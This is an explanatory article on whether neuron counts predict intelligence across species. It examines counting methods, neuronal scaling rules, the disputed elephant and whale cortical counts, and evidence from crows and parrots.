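# Elephants, whales and birds as tests of whether neuron number predicts intelligence

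## Why count neurons instead of weighing brains?

Biologists who compare species have long looked for a measurable feature of the brain that goes with intelligence, by which they usually mean how flexible and complex an animal's behaviour is. Brain size, the obvious candidate, fails among the largest brains. A fin whale's brain weighs about 7 kg and an African elephant's 4.5 to 5 kg, against about 1.5 kg for a human, yet nobody has shown that whales or elephants match human cognition. Over the past two decades the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, first in Rio de Janeiro and later at Vanderbilt University, has argued for counting neurons instead, the cells that process and pass on signals, and especially those in one part of the brain.

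That part is the cerebral cortex, the folded outer part of the mammalian forebrain, which is central to perception, planning and flexible behaviour. The neocortex is its largest portion. The bird counterpart consists of clusters of cells rather than a folded sheet, and anatomists use the word pallium for the part of the forebrain that includes both the mammalian cortex and the bird equivalent. The cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain, is best known for coordinating movement, though it also exchanges signals with the cortex. In most mammals it holds about four neurons for every one in the cortex, so most of the neurons in a whole-brain count are in the cerebellum. The human cortex makes up 82% of the brain's mass but holds only 19% of its neurons.

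### Correcting for body size

Before anyone had usable neuron counts, researchers usually dealt with the elephant problem by correcting for body size. They reasoned that a big animal needs a lot of brain just to run its body, and that only the surplus is available for more intelligent behavior. In 1973 Harry Jerison turned this idea into the encephalization quotient, which is a species' brain mass divided by the brain mass expected for an animal of its body mass. The expected mass comes from a curve fitted through many species, so a quotient of 2 means that the brain is twice as heavy as the curve predicts. Humans score between 7 and 8, the highest of any mammal, and whales and dolphins score around 3.

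The encephalization quotient ranks humans first, which was much of its appeal, but it ranks other species poorly. Capuchin monkeys score above the great apes, although the apes outperform them on cognitive tests. The African elephant scores 1.3, about the same as a squirrel, a camel or a walrus. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) point out in *The elephant brain in numbers* that this score is hard to reconcile with what observers have recorded of elephant behaviour.

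In *The Human Brain in Numbers*, Herculano-Houzel (2009) objected that the encephalization quotient, the ratio of actual to expected brain mass, leaves out the absolute amount of brain. A small brain with a high quotient may still have less surplus tissue than a large brain with a modest one. The expected mass also depends on which species are used to calculate it. Humans score 7 to 8 when compared with mammals in general, but only a little over 3 when compared with monkeys and apes alone. In her own sample, which also included more distant primate relatives such as galagos, the human brain was within 10% of the expected mass, for a quotient close to 1. She suspects that the gorilla and the orangutan are the exceptions, because their bodies are unusually large for their brains.

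A 2007 meta-analysis by Deaner and colleagues found that absolute brain size, with no correction for body size, was the best predictor of cognitive ability across non-human primates. Brain size is a poor guide between orders of mammals, though. Cows and horses have brains four to five times larger than a macaque's. The capybara, a giant South American rodent, has a 75 g brain but a much simpler range of behaviour than the capuchin monkey, whose brain weighs 52 g. Herculano-Houzel calls the superiority of monkeys over cows "anecdotally evident", so this evidence is weaker than the primate data. One possible explanation is that a gram of cow brain and a gram of monkey brain contain different numbers of neurons, which can be tested only by counting them.

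### Two ways to count

Researchers estimate the number of cells in a brain by counting a sample and scaling up. The two main methods differ in how researchers prepare the tissue before counting.

Stereology is a way to estimate the number of neurons while keeping the tissue's structure intact. The researcher cuts the preserved brain into thin sections, stains them and looks at them under a microscope. Cutting tissue also cuts cells, so the number of cell fragments in the sections differs from the number of cells in the brain, according to stereology.info's *The Optical Fractionator*. Stereologists therefore take sections at regular intervals from a random starting point and place small three-dimensional counting boxes at regular sites on each. They count a cell only if one unique point on it, such as its top, falls inside a box, so no cell is counted twice. If the boxes together make up one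 ten-thousandth of the cortex's volume, the researcher multiplies the count by ten thousand to estimate the total.

Stereology assumes that the sampled boxes represent the whole, which is difficult to ensure in the cortex because neurons are denser in some regions and layers than in others. Plaza-Alonso, Alonso-Nanclares and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex*, list unrepresentative samples and double counting among the method's main hazards. Tissue that shrinks unevenly during preparation can also bias the estimate. Stereology works best in small, uniform areas with clear boundaries, according to *Use of flow cytometry for high-throughput cell population estimates in brain tissue*. A whale's cortex is large and uneven and lacks clear boundaries, and the dispute over how many neurons it holds is largely about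 whether earlier researchers sampled enough of it.

The isotropic fractionator, which Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published in 2005, removes the unevenness by destroying the tissue. *The Isotropic Fractionator* (Herculano-Houzel, 2014) describes the procedure. A technician soaks the tissue in paraformaldehyde for at least two weeks to toughen the cell nuclei, then dissects out the structure of interest and weighs it. The technician grinds the structure in a glass tube with a detergent, which dissolves the cells' outer membranes and leaves the nuclei whole and loose in the liquid. The technician then adds a dye that makes DNA glow, tops the liquid up to a known volume, shakes it until the nuclei are evenly spread, and counts the nuclei in four small samples.

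Suppose the samples average 80 nuclei in a ten-thousandth of a millilitre. That makes 800,000 per millilitre, and if the liquid fills 50 millilitres, the tissue contained 40 million cells. To find out how many were neurons, the technician treats a portion with an antibody to NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of most neurons but not in other cells. If 200 of 500 nuclei take up the stain, then 40% of the cells, or 16 million, were neurons.

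The method depends on every cell having exactly one nucleus and all the nuclei ending up in the tube. Plaza-Alonso and colleagues warn that grinding can break nuclei, which would make the count too low. The stain also misses a few kinds of neuron, including the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum. Careless dissection puts tissue from one region into another region's total. Once the tissue is liquid, nobody can tell which layer a neuron came from, which matters if some neurons contribute more to intelligence than others.

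Miller, Balaram, Young and Kaas compared the two methods on a single chimpanzee in *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number* (2014). They dissolved the primary visual cortex of the right hemisphere, counted its nuclei by eye and by machine, and applied stereology to slices from the left. The three estimates matched. Herculano-Houzel cites this as one of two independent validations, though Kaas has co-authored many of the counts at issue with her. The study also tested only one well-defined area, where stereology ought to do well. It gives good reason to trust both methods when researchers use them carefully, but it is weaker evidence for counts from a thinly sampled cortex weighing two kilograms.

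### Neuronal scaling rules

With neuron counts from enough related species, researchers can fit a neuronal scaling rule, an equation that relates the mass of a brain or brain part to its number of neurons within that group. Early results showed that rodents and primates differ sharply. By the 2009 figures, a tenfold increase in neurons makes a rodent brain about 35 times heavier but a primate brain only 11 times heavier. Consistent with this, the capybara, a rodent, has about 0.3 billion neurons in its cortex, while the capuchin monkey has 1.1 billion in a lighter brain.

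The difference comes from neuronal density, the number of neurons in a milligram of tissue. In most mammals it drops steeply as the cortex gets bigger. In *Not All Brains Are Made the Same*, Herculano-Houzel (2011) found that density in rodents and rabbits varies with cortical mass raised to the power −0.424, so a cortex ten times heavier has only about 38% of the density. Kazu and colleagues, in a *Corrigendum* to their study of even-toed ungulates, give almost the same exponent for that group, −0.425, with densities from 7,276 neurons per milligram in the pig to 3,574 in the greater kudu. The primate exponent is −0.168, which leaves about 68% of the density after the same tenfold growth. The common statement that primates keep their density constant is therefore a slight simplification, although Herculano-Houzel's 2009 paper, which covered fewer species, reported no systematic fall in primates.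 Non-neuronal cells keep roughly the same density in all these animals, so neurons that are further apart must be larger on average, counting all their branches.

The effect on totals is easiest to see in the equations for cortical neurons that Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, take from an earlier paper by Herculano-Houzel. With N for the number of cortical neurons and M for brain mass in grams, they are:

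- Primates: N = e^17.125 × M^0.933
- Even-toed ungulates and whales: N = e^17.052 × M^0.600

The first factor in each formula is nearly the same, about 27 million for primates and 25 million for the others, so the difference in neuron count comes almost entirely from the exponent. For a primate brain of 1,000 g, M^0.933 is about 630, and multiplying by 27 million gives roughly 17 billion cortical neurons. For a brain of the same mass in the other group, M^0.600 is about 63, and multiplying by 25 million gives about 1.6 billion.

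| Brain mass | Primate rule | Even-toed ungulate and whale rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 g | 2.0 billion | 0.4 billion |
| 1,000 g | 17 billion | 1.6 billion |
| Effect of tenfold growth | × 8.6 | × 4.0 |

The gap between the groups therefore widens with size, from a factor of five at 100 g to nearly eleven at 1,000 g. If the second equation held at sizes far beyond those of any real animal, an ungulate would need a brain of about 48 kg to have as many cortical neurons as a person.

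These lines are fitted through species averages, sometimes for very few species. The original ungulate rule rested on five. The 2009 analysis also did not correct for closely related species not being independent data. However, the general contrast does not depend on one laboratory's work. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, a review that draws partly on older counts by other researchers, also describes a milder fall in neuron density among primates. Testing whether whales follow the ungulate rule requires counting neurons in a whale brain.

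### The human brain as a large primate brain

Researchers had long repeated that the human brain has 100 billion neurons, a figure for which Herculano-Houzel could find no original source. In 2009 she and her colleagues applied the fractionator to four men's brains and found an average of 86 billion, with about 16 billion in the cortex and 69 billion in the cerebellum. The primate rules of the time predicted 93 billion for a 1.5 kg brain. That close match led to the thesis that the human brain is a linearly scaled-up primate brain. On this view, it has the ordinary cellular makeup of a primate brain, including densely packed neurons, and is the largest of them.

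The fit is much better for the whole brain than for the cortex. The 2009 rules predicted 25 billion cortical neurons, and Herculano-Houzel described the 16 billion as "slightly below expectations", which understates a shortfall of more than a third. The later equation does little better, giving 24.5 billion for a human brain of 1,460 g, against 16.3 billion counted. The cerebellum has rather more neurons than predicted, which makes up part of the difference in the total. A cortical count below the prediction doesn't support the idea that humans have a specially enriched cortex, but it does show how far a single species can be from its group's rule.

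The well-known human neuron counts are uncertain. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) used data from four brains to calculate a 95% confidence interval of 73 to 99 billion for the average. Another study, of five elderly women, found an average of 67 billion, with an interval that barely overlaps the first. In that group, the two lightest brains had the most neurons, about 72 billion each. As Herculano-Houzel also points out, scaling rules between species don't justify ranking people by head size.

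Counts for the cortex vary even more. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* reports that Pakkenberg and Gundersen used stereology on 94 Danish brains and found about 19 billion neocortical neurons in women and 23 billion in men, with individuals ranging from 14.7 to 32 billion. *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies with averages of 16.5, 21 and 10.2 billion. The lowest average is not far above the 8 to 9 billion that Herculano-Houzel and Kaas estimated for gorillas and orangutans. Differences of a few billion between species therefore deserve little weight, particularly when the counts come from different methods.

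Herculano-Houzel hypothesizes from the counts that the absolute number of neurons in the cortex, or in the pallium when birds are included, tracks cognitive ability across species, whatever the size of the brain or body. The hypothesis assumes that neurons are roughly equal units of processing. Her earlier version combined the cortex with the cerebellum, but she narrowed it to the cortex in the paper that reported the elephant's enormous cerebellar count. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues give special weight to associative neurons, which are in regions that combine information rather than serving mainly one sense or movement. The hypothesis would be seriously weakened if a whale or an elephant turned out to have more cortical neurons than a human but lacked comparable abilities, or if the cleverest birds turned out to have very few neurons in the pallium.

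## Do elephants or whales have more cortical neurons than humans?

Elephants almost certainly do not have more cortical neurons than humans. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues obtained the brain of one adult male African elephant from an authorised cull in Zimbabwe. They cut the right half into 381 pieces, counted the neurons with the isotropic fractionator, and doubled the totals. The brain weighed 4.6 kg and had 257 billion neurons, three times the human average, but 250.7 billion of them were in the cerebellum. The cortex had twice the mass of a human cortex but 5.6 billion neurons, about a third of the human 16.3 billion.

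Elephants' cortical neurons are big and far apart. The cortex's grey matter, where most of its neurons' cell bodies lie, has 3,661 neurons per milligram in an elephant and 21,450 in a human. Researchers inferred that an elephant's cortical neurons, including their branches, are on average 10 to 40 times larger than those of other mammals.

These figures come from half of one brain, but an older estimate supports them. In 1987 the anatomist Herbert Haug used stereology on another elephant, and the neuron densities he measured imply 7 to 8 billion cortical neurons. That is somewhat higher but still less than half the human number.

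The elephant's cortical count falls between the 1 to 3 billion of macaques and baboons and the 8 to 9 billion estimated for great apes. Herculano-Houzel and her co-authors found it "tempting to speculate" that this explains why elephants, like apes, cooperate on tasks and recognise themselves in mirrors. Two shared abilities are weak evidence for ranking intelligence by neuron count, and an Asian elephant did badly in a self-control test given to many species.

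### From the whole brain to the cortex alone

The elephant refuted the earlier form of the hypothesis, which counted neurons in the cerebellum as well as the cortex. By that count, an elephant has 256 billion neurons and a human has about 85 billion.

*The Paradox of the Elephant Brain* in Nautilus, an extract from Herculano-Houzel's 2016 book, sets out her reasoning before the elephant's neurons were counted. The cortex and cerebellum exchange signals and together hold nearly all the brain's neurons, so she expected ability to correlate equally well with the number of neurons in either one or in the whole brain. If the elephant had more neurons than a human, her hypothesis "would be disproved". It did have more, and she then linked ability to the number of neurons in the cortex alone.

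The change was not wholly improvised, because she had already expected the human cortex in particular to have more neurons than the elephant's. She had calculated that an elephant would have 3 billion cortical neurons if its brain scaled like a rodent's, or 62 billion if it scaled like a primate's. She found 5.6 billion, which is close to the rodent figure. The rodent rule was much less accurate for the cerebellum, where it predicted 21 billion neurons, a twelfth of the actual number. For the whole brain, BioNumbers' *Predicted number of neurons in elephant brains* lists a prediction of 23 billion from her 2009 paper. She had therefore roughly predicted the cortical count that the new version relies on, but not the whole-brain count that made a new version necessary.

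She justified the change by arguing that anyone who ties cognition to cerebellar neurons must accept that elephants are cleverer than people. She therefore assumed that people are cleverer than elephants and chose the measure that gives that ranking. It may well be the right measure, but elephants are poor evidence for it because she used them to choose it.

A better defence is that the extra cerebellar neurons aren't used for cognition. This elephant had 45 cerebellar neurons for each cortical one. At the usual ratio of about 4, its cerebellum would hold around 24 billion neurons, leaving a surplus of about 227 billion. Herculano-Houzel's group proposes that only the proportionate share works with the cortex on cognition, while the surplus handles sensation and movement. The trunk is the obvious candidate for needing so many, because its tip is very sensitive and it has no bones or joints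 to limit how it can bend.

The group also considered infrasound, the very low calls that elephants use over long distances, but thought it a less likely explanation. Echolocating bats have unusual calls too, but their cerebella are relatively large because their cortex is small rather than because they have extra cerebellar neurons.

But the cerebellum does contribute to cognition. It forms loops with the entire cortex, including the prefrontal areas involved in planning, and the parts connected to those areas expanded along with them in primate evolution. Studies of people have linked it to attention, working memory and language. Whether the elephant's extra cerebellar neurons contribute to cognition depends on what they connect to, and Herculano-Houzel and her co-authors acknowledged that those connections had yet to be traced. Leaving out 227 billion neurons therefore rests on a plausible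 guess made after the count, so the hypothesis that only cortical neurons matter needed a test on other large brains.

### Thirty-seven billion neurons in a pilot whale

The first such test counted against it. Five months after the elephant paper, *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues, 2014) reported stereological counts from ten long-finned pilot whales, which are large members of the dolphin family. The animals came from a hunt in the Faroe Islands. Their brains weighed 3,608 g on average, and their neocortices had a mean of 37.2 billion neurons (range 29.1 to 46.3 billion). That mean is nearly twice what the same Copenhagen laboratory had found in people.

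The team sampled one hemisphere of each brain and counted about 198 neurons per animal, so each counted neuron represents nearly 190 million neurons. They estimated the sampling error for a single animal's total at around 8%.

Mortensen and colleagues reasoned that if the absolute number of neurons predicted cognitive ability, pilot whales should surpass every other species studied, including humans. They judged comparisons of neuron number and cognition across orders of animals to be "of limited value". Their argument depends on the premise that pilot whales are not more intelligent than people. Few biologists would dispute this, but the team acknowledged that the cognitive abilities of pilot whales are unknown.

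### The minke whale recount

Herculano-Houzel's group suspected that the whale counts were wrong, rather than the hypothesis. To check, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues used the fractionator on the northern minke whale, a species the Copenhagen laboratory had already counted. The minke is a baleen whale, which filters its food from the water, whereas pilot whales and other dolphins are toothed whales. In 2007 Eriksen and Pakkenberg, in *Total neocortical cell number in the mysticete brain*, had estimated that the minke's neocortex contains 12.8 billion neurons and 98.2 billion glia, the brain's supporting cells.

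The new study used the right half of one male's brain, obtained from Iceland's commercial whaling. The team divided the cortex into 148 blocks and counted the neurons in every block. They doubled the total to estimate 3.2 billion neurons for the whole cortex, a quarter of the earlier figure. The cortex weighed 2 kg. A cortex of that mass would have 3.4 billion neurons under the scaling rule for non-primate mammals and 35.9 billion under the rule for primates.

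The team then applied the rule for even-toed ungulates, the whales' closest living relatives, to whales whose neurons nobody had counted with the fractionator. The rule gives 5.2 billion cortical neurons for a fin whale, 5.1 billion for a blue whale and 4.7 billion for a killer whale. For a brain of the Copenhagen pilot whales' average mass, it gives about 3.5 billion, less than a tenth of the number Mortensen and colleagues reported.

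The counterexample, however, is the pilot whale, not the minke whale, which would have fewer cortical neurons than a human even at 12.8 billion. The 2025 study bears on the pilot whale only indirectly, by suggesting that the Copenhagen counts are unreliable and that one equation covers all whales. The study acknowledges that the second point needs data from more species. Co-author Herculano-Houzel also has a stake in the answer, as the hypothesis's main proponent. She edits the journal that published the study, although the journal kept her out of its review.

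### Can sparse sampling explain the gap?

Avelino-de-Souza and her co-authors attribute the high counts to undersampling. Eriksen and Pakkenberg examined 12 or 13 sections out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons per brain, which the critics estimate is less than one per counting box. Glia are much more common, so the same boxes would have contained many of them. The critics think this is why the two methods agree about glia but disagree about neurons.

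Sparse sampling, however, makes an estimate noisy without pushing it upwards. If the minke really has 3.2 billion cortical neurons, the boxes in which 215 neurons were counted should have held about 54. The mismatch is larger for the pilot whales. If each had 3.5 billion neurons, the Copenhagen team should have counted around 19 per whale, but the lowest count in any of the ten was 145. Chance alone would not produce such high counts in all ten animals.

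Uneven neuron density is not enough to explain the fourfold difference between the estimates either. In the recounted minke, the densest block of grey matter had 4,510 neurons per milligram against an average of 2,367, so a stereologist who sampled only that block would overestimate the total by a factor of 1.9. One of the methods must have a systematic error, at least when applied to whales.

The error could be in the fractionator count, since any neuron that failed to take up the antibody stain would have been counted as non-neuronal. The researchers reply that their total of 133.5 billion non-neuronal cells is an excellent match for the 2007 figure of 98.2 billion glia, after allowing for blood vessel cells. But if the stain had missed 9.6 billion neurons, correcting the error would lower the non-neuronal total by only 7%, and the match would look nearly as good.

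The counts being compared may also cover different tissue. In the pilot whale study, the Copenhagen group counted only cells in the grey matter. The figure of 133.5 billion non-neuronal cells for the minke includes white matter, and its grey matter alone has 47.5 billion. If the 2007 study also counted only grey matter, the two methods disagree about glia as well, by a factor of at least two, and the miscounting was not limited to neurons.

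Still, there is little positive evidence that the stain failed. It would have had to miss three of every four cortical neurons, yet in the same animal's cerebellum it labelled about as many neurons as the scaling rules predict. The cortical count would also have had to match the group's scaling rule by chance. The one odd result is in the brainstem and other deep structures, where the team found about a third of the neuronal density they expected. They suggest that whales need fewer neurons there because they have no limbs, but a stain that worked poorly in those regions would produce the same result.

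The Copenhagen laboratory's counts of other species suggest something specific to marine mammals. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* lists these counts alongside brain masses, so they can be compared with the equation for ungulates and whales.

| Species | Brain mass | Stereological count | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Göttingen minipig | 79 g | 0.33 billion | 0.35 billion |
| Domestic pig | 134 g | 0.43 billion | 0.48 billion |
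| Harbor porpoise | 413 g | 15 billion | 0.9 billion |
| Minke whale | 2,140 g | 13 billion | 2.5 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 3,608 g | 37.2 billion | 3.5 billion |

Stereology and the fractionator's rule agree to within about 10% for pigs but differ by a factor of 16 for the porpoise. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues predict 2.2 billion neurons for the porpoise, but they use a brain mass of 1,735 g, four times the Copenhagen figure. The Copenhagen laboratory also reports 6 billion neurons in the neocortex of a harp seal, more than the elephant has, in a brain of 215 g. Either sea mammals pack neurons unusually densely, or something about their tissue causes errors when people identify neurons by shape under a microscope.

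Ridgway, Brownson and colleagues (2019), from a different laboratory, also reported high densities in *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums*. They had counted neurons in four patches of cortex from each animal, mostly in the 1980s. Their averages range from 11,282 neurons per cubic millimetre in a Cuvier's beaked whale to 20,866 in a common dolphin. A cubic millimetre of cortex weighs about a milligram, so these are five to nine times the minke's density. They rank the killer whale above every other mammal in number of cortical neurons, and their figures for its density and grey matter imply a total of about 43 billion.

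Avelino-de-Souza and her co-authors object that these averages give equal weight to every layer of the cortex, although the outermost layer is thick and nearly empty in whales. They are right about the weighting, since the killer whale's 16,270 is exactly the mean of six layer figures. The outermost layer's figure is 494, and the others range from 11,490 to 37,165. Even if the outermost layer took up half the thickness of the cortex, the average would be about 6,000 and the total about 16 billion, the same as in humans. Other errors could bring the total lower. Four patches may not represent a whole cortex, and the tissue was embedded in paraffin, which shrinks it and makes cells look more tightly packed.

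The oldest whale count, made by Donald Tower in 1954, raises the same doubt. Tower counted neurons through the full depth of a fin whale's cortex and found 6,500 to 7,000 per milligram, which Avelino-de-Souza and her co-authors accept as within the range of their rule. If grey matter makes up about 42% of a fin whale's brain, as it does of a minke's, that density implies roughly 20 billion cortical neurons, not the 5.2 billion they predict.

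The minke has fewer cortical neurons than a human on either count, but the question is open for the dolphin family and the largest whales. The hypothesis that neuron number predicts intelligence can hold even if the pilot whale's true number is above 3.5 billion, as long as the Copenhagen figure is at least about twice too high. If that figure is inflated fourfold, as the minke's seems to be, a pilot whale has around 9 billion. The most useful next step would be a fractionator count of a pilot whale or another dolphin. As an easier check, a stereologist could count the Icelandic minke's left hemisphere, the other half of the same animal's brain, which is in storage.

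In *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025) withdrew one of their earlier arguments against neuron counts, that whales have more cortical neurons than humans but no superior abilities. They wrote that new data suggest the old counts "may have greatly overestimated" the numbers. That is a good reason to drop the argument, but it does not amount to endorsing the figure of 3.2 billion. They kept their wider objections to neuron counts.

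### Whale cognition and the cost of a large brain

Behaviour can't settle the dispute, because researchers have tested so few whales. Nearly all the experimental evidence comes from captive bottlenose dolphins. They can learn to use symbols, judge which of two quantities is smaller, and recognise themselves in a mirror. Paul Manger, a neuroanatomist and co-author of both the elephant and the minke counts, disputes that any of this is exceptional. He argues, among other things, that dolphins have not shown the highest stage of object permanence, the ability to keep track of a hidden object when it moves unseen. Avelino-de-Souza and her co-authors place the minke between monkeys and great apes, but they infer this from its neuron count rather than from its behaviour.

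If whales are not unusually intelligent, their large brains need another explanation. Manger proposed in 2006 that whales evolved them to keep warm as the oceans cooled, around 32 million years ago. By one estimate, water draws heat from a body 90 times faster than air at the same temperature. Under this hypothesis, glia produce much of the heat, and a large brain with sparse neurons has many glia per neuron. In minke whales, about 56% of the glia in white matter and 36% of those in grey matter contain proteins that researchers think allow cells to release energy as heat. All of the minke's cortical neurons contain a related protein, compared with around 35% of those in even-toed ungulates.

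In 2008, Lori Marino and colleagues, who think that complex social lives drove the growth of whale brains, called Manger's idea "a claim in search of evidence". Having these proteins means the cells could produce heat, but it doesn't show that whales evolved large brains for that purpose.

Diving provides evidence on both sides. Ridgway and colleagues note that grey matter uses a lot of oxygen. Killer whales, which are dolphins with large, neuron-rich brains, dive for little more than ten minutes, while a beaked whale of similar body size can stay under for over two hours. The beaked whale has about twice as many glia per neuron, as one might expect if glia help to warm the brain in deep, cold water. But dolphins' extra neurons seem to shorten their dives, so the neurons presumably do something useful. Ridgway and colleagues suggest that they help dolphins catch fast, high-calorie prey near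 the surface.

Each whale neuron may also do less processing. Minke neurons have shorter and less branched dendrites, the fibres that receive signals, than those of the giraffe, an even-toed ungulate with a much smaller brain. Ridgway and his co-authors caution that differences in how researchers preserved the brains could exaggerate the gap. If the gap is real, the hypothesis could be consistent with even 37 billion neurons in a pilot whale, but only without the assumption behind comparing species by neuron count, that a neuron contributes about as much to intelligence in every species.

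## How can crows and parrots rival apes with such small brains?

Crows and parrots fit more neurons into a gram of brain than mammals do, and a larger share of those neurons are in the pallium. As a result, the biggest-brained of these birds have about as many pallial neurons as some monkeys have in their cortex. A chimpanzee's cortex, however, has about six times as many neurons as a raven's pallium. Neuron counts can therefore explain why these birds rival monkeys, but not fully why they rival apes, if they really do.

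### The cylinder task

In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues published one of the largest comparisons of animal cognition, covering 567 animals from 36 species, of which 23 were primates and only seven were birds. The study used two tasks, which Beran (2015) describes in *The comparative science of "self-control"*. In the cylinder task, an animal learns to take food from an opaque tube through an open end. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, and the animal fails if it reaches straight for the food and hits the wall. In the A-not-B task, the animal gets used to finding food in one place, watches the experimenter move it, and fails if it searches the old place.

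Great apes did best, and absolute brain size predicted the scores better than relative brain size or social group size did. The Asian elephant did badly despite having the largest brain in the sample. The trend may not extend far beyond primates. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* (2025) notes that the correlation with brain size was significant among monkeys and apes but not among the other mammals.

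Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, gave the cylinder task to 25 birds of the crow genus, *Corvus*. Each bird had ten trials with the transparent tube. The five ravens succeeded in every trial, the ten jackdaws in 97% and the ten New Caledonian crows in 92%. Chimpanzees had scored 100%, bonobos 95% and gorillas 94.4%. A chimpanzee's brain is about 25 times the size of a raven's, and a gorilla's is 94 times the size of a jackdaw's.

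Brain size predicted the scores within a sample of ten bird species. It failed only in comparisons between birds and mammals, as one would expect if the number of neurons matters and birds fit more of them into the same volume. Kabadayi and colleagues raised that possibility but had no neuron counts for birds.

The task is a crude measure of intelligence, though. Cats do as well on it as apes and crows, according to *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation*, and changing the size of the tube changes the scores. Experience also matters. The 25 birds had been familiar with transparent surfaces since they were young, whereas four of the seven bird species in the 2014 study improved over the ten trials, perhaps because they were still learning about transparent plastic. When ravens and chimpanzees both score 100%, the task can't show which would do better at something harder.

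Parrots did much worse, averaging 45% against 96% for the crow genus in *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation*, although their neurons are about as densely packed. That counts against the idea that pallial neurons determine performance, unless the task is a bad test for parrots. Parrots do well when they must turn down a small reward now for a better one later, which is what psychologists usually mean by self-control. Beran objected that MacLean's tasks measure something simpler, the ability to hold back a movement.

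The A-not-B results have a similar weakness. Only monkeys and apes beat chance on that task, and birds as a group did not. But *Development of cognition in corvids* (Miller, Claisse and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 14 New Caledonian crows all failed at first. The experimenters then trained some of them to follow food in a human hand and others to inhibit a response. Only the birds trained to follow the hand improved, so the crows had probably failed because they lost track of the food, not because they lacked self-control.

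### Ravens and apes on the same test battery

Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, used a wider range of tasks. They took tests that other researchers had given to chimpanzees and orangutans and adapted them so that a bird could answer with its beak. Eight hand-raised ravens took nine physical and six social tasks at the ages of 4, 8, 12 and 16 months. For example, they had to track food under shuffled cups, choose the larger of two amounts, or find food by following a person's pointing finger.

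The ravens did about as well as the apes with quantities and with reading a person's intentions. They did slightly worse on causal and communicative tasks and clearly worse on spatial ones. They had reached this level by four months of age. The low spatial scores are surprising because ravens hide food and find it again. Pika and colleagues wondered whether the ravens did poorly because they saw the experimenter as a competitor for the food.

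The ravens were a small sample of eight birds from four pairs of siblings, and one stopped cooperating during the second round. The two people who tested the ravens had also raised them. Four parrot species took the same battery of tests with people who had not raised them, and the parrots performed at chance in all six groups of tasks. Other experiments show that parrots can do much more, so the battery may partly measure how comfortable an animal is with its testers.

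The ape scores are also a weaker benchmark than they seem, because long-tailed macaques and baboons did about as well on this battery. Chimpanzees outscored macaques only in spatial understanding and tool use. Ravens that match chimpanzees here may therefore be no more capable than macaques, which would fit the neuron counts much better.

The evidence for ape-like intelligence comes from more than one battery of tests, however. *Why birds are smart* (Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose, 2024) cites two reviews, one covering eight areas of cognition and the other 28, that found corvids (the crow family) and parrots on a par with non-human primates. Ravens, for instance, will pass up a small treat for a tool or token that earns them a larger treat the next day. Miller and colleagues likewise hold that corvids and primates evolved similar abilities separately. Every corvid species tested for the highest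 stage of object permanence, which Manger says dolphins have not reached, has shown at least some evidence of it, although no carrion crow passed the hardest task.

Not everyone ranks crows with apes. *NSF Workshop Report* (2025) describes them as comparable to "some primates". *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity* notes that researchers have no equivalent of an IQ test that works across species, and that many corvid feats could be specialised adaptations. The case for corvid intelligence also rests partly on combining the skills of different species. New Caledonian crows are the best toolmakers, while Clark's nutcrackers hold the record for spatial memory, with around 10,000 food stores. A species can excel at one such skill without being generally intelligent.

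### More neurons per gram, and more of them in the pallium

Two months after the raven experiment, Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues published the missing neuron counts in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016). The team, which included Herculano-Houzel, used her isotropic fractionator on 28 bird species. Parrots and songbirds (which include corvids) had on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass.

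Neuron counts ranged from 227 million to 3.14 billion in parrots and from 136 million to 2.17 billion in songbirds. These are almost certainly totals for the whole brain, although Lewis (2016), in *Bird Brains Have Numerous Neurons*, gives them as figures for the pallium. Güntürkün and colleagues put the pallial count of the raven, the largest songbird, at only 1.2 billion.

In the University of Vienna's *Birds Pack More Neurons into Smaller Brains* (2016), Tecumseh Fitch, another co-author, explained why bird neurons are so densely packed. The mammalian neocortex is a sheet with six layers, so it can gain neurons only by spreading sideways. The neurons end up further apart and need longer, thicker connections, which take up almost half the space in the human cortex. Neurons in a bird's pallium are clustered close to the ones they work with, so they need fewer long connections. Bird neurons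 are also smaller.

Clusters alone don't keep neurons dense, because ostriches have clusters but far sparser neurons than crows. In *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance in corvid species*, Ströckens, Neves and colleagues (2022) compared three corvids with ostriches, pigeons and chickens, using four animals of each species. The carrion crow's pallium had 156,000 neurons per milligram, about seven times the density of human grey matter. Pigeons had 118,000 and chickens 145,000, but their pallia had at most a fifth of the crow's mass. The ostrich's pallium was three and a half times heavier than the crow's and had only 27,000 neurons per milligram. Crows are unusual because their neurons stay densely packed in a larger brain, much as primates' neurons do compared with those of other mammals.

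The other advantage is where the neurons are. Gutiérrez-Ibáñez, Iwaniuk and Wylie (2018), in *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit*, compare the pallium with the cerebellum:

| Group | Pallial neurons per cerebellar neuron |
|---|---|
| Parrots | 1.6 |
| Songbirds | 0.98 |
| Other birds | 0.7 |
| Mammals | 0.26 |

If a parrot and a mammal each had a billion neurons in these two structures combined, the pallium would hold about 615 million of the parrot's and 206 million of the mammal's. Together with denser packing, this larger share can give a bird many more pallial neurons than a mammal whose brain weighs the same. A rook's brain weighs the same as that of a marmoset, a small monkey, but has three times as many pallial neurons.

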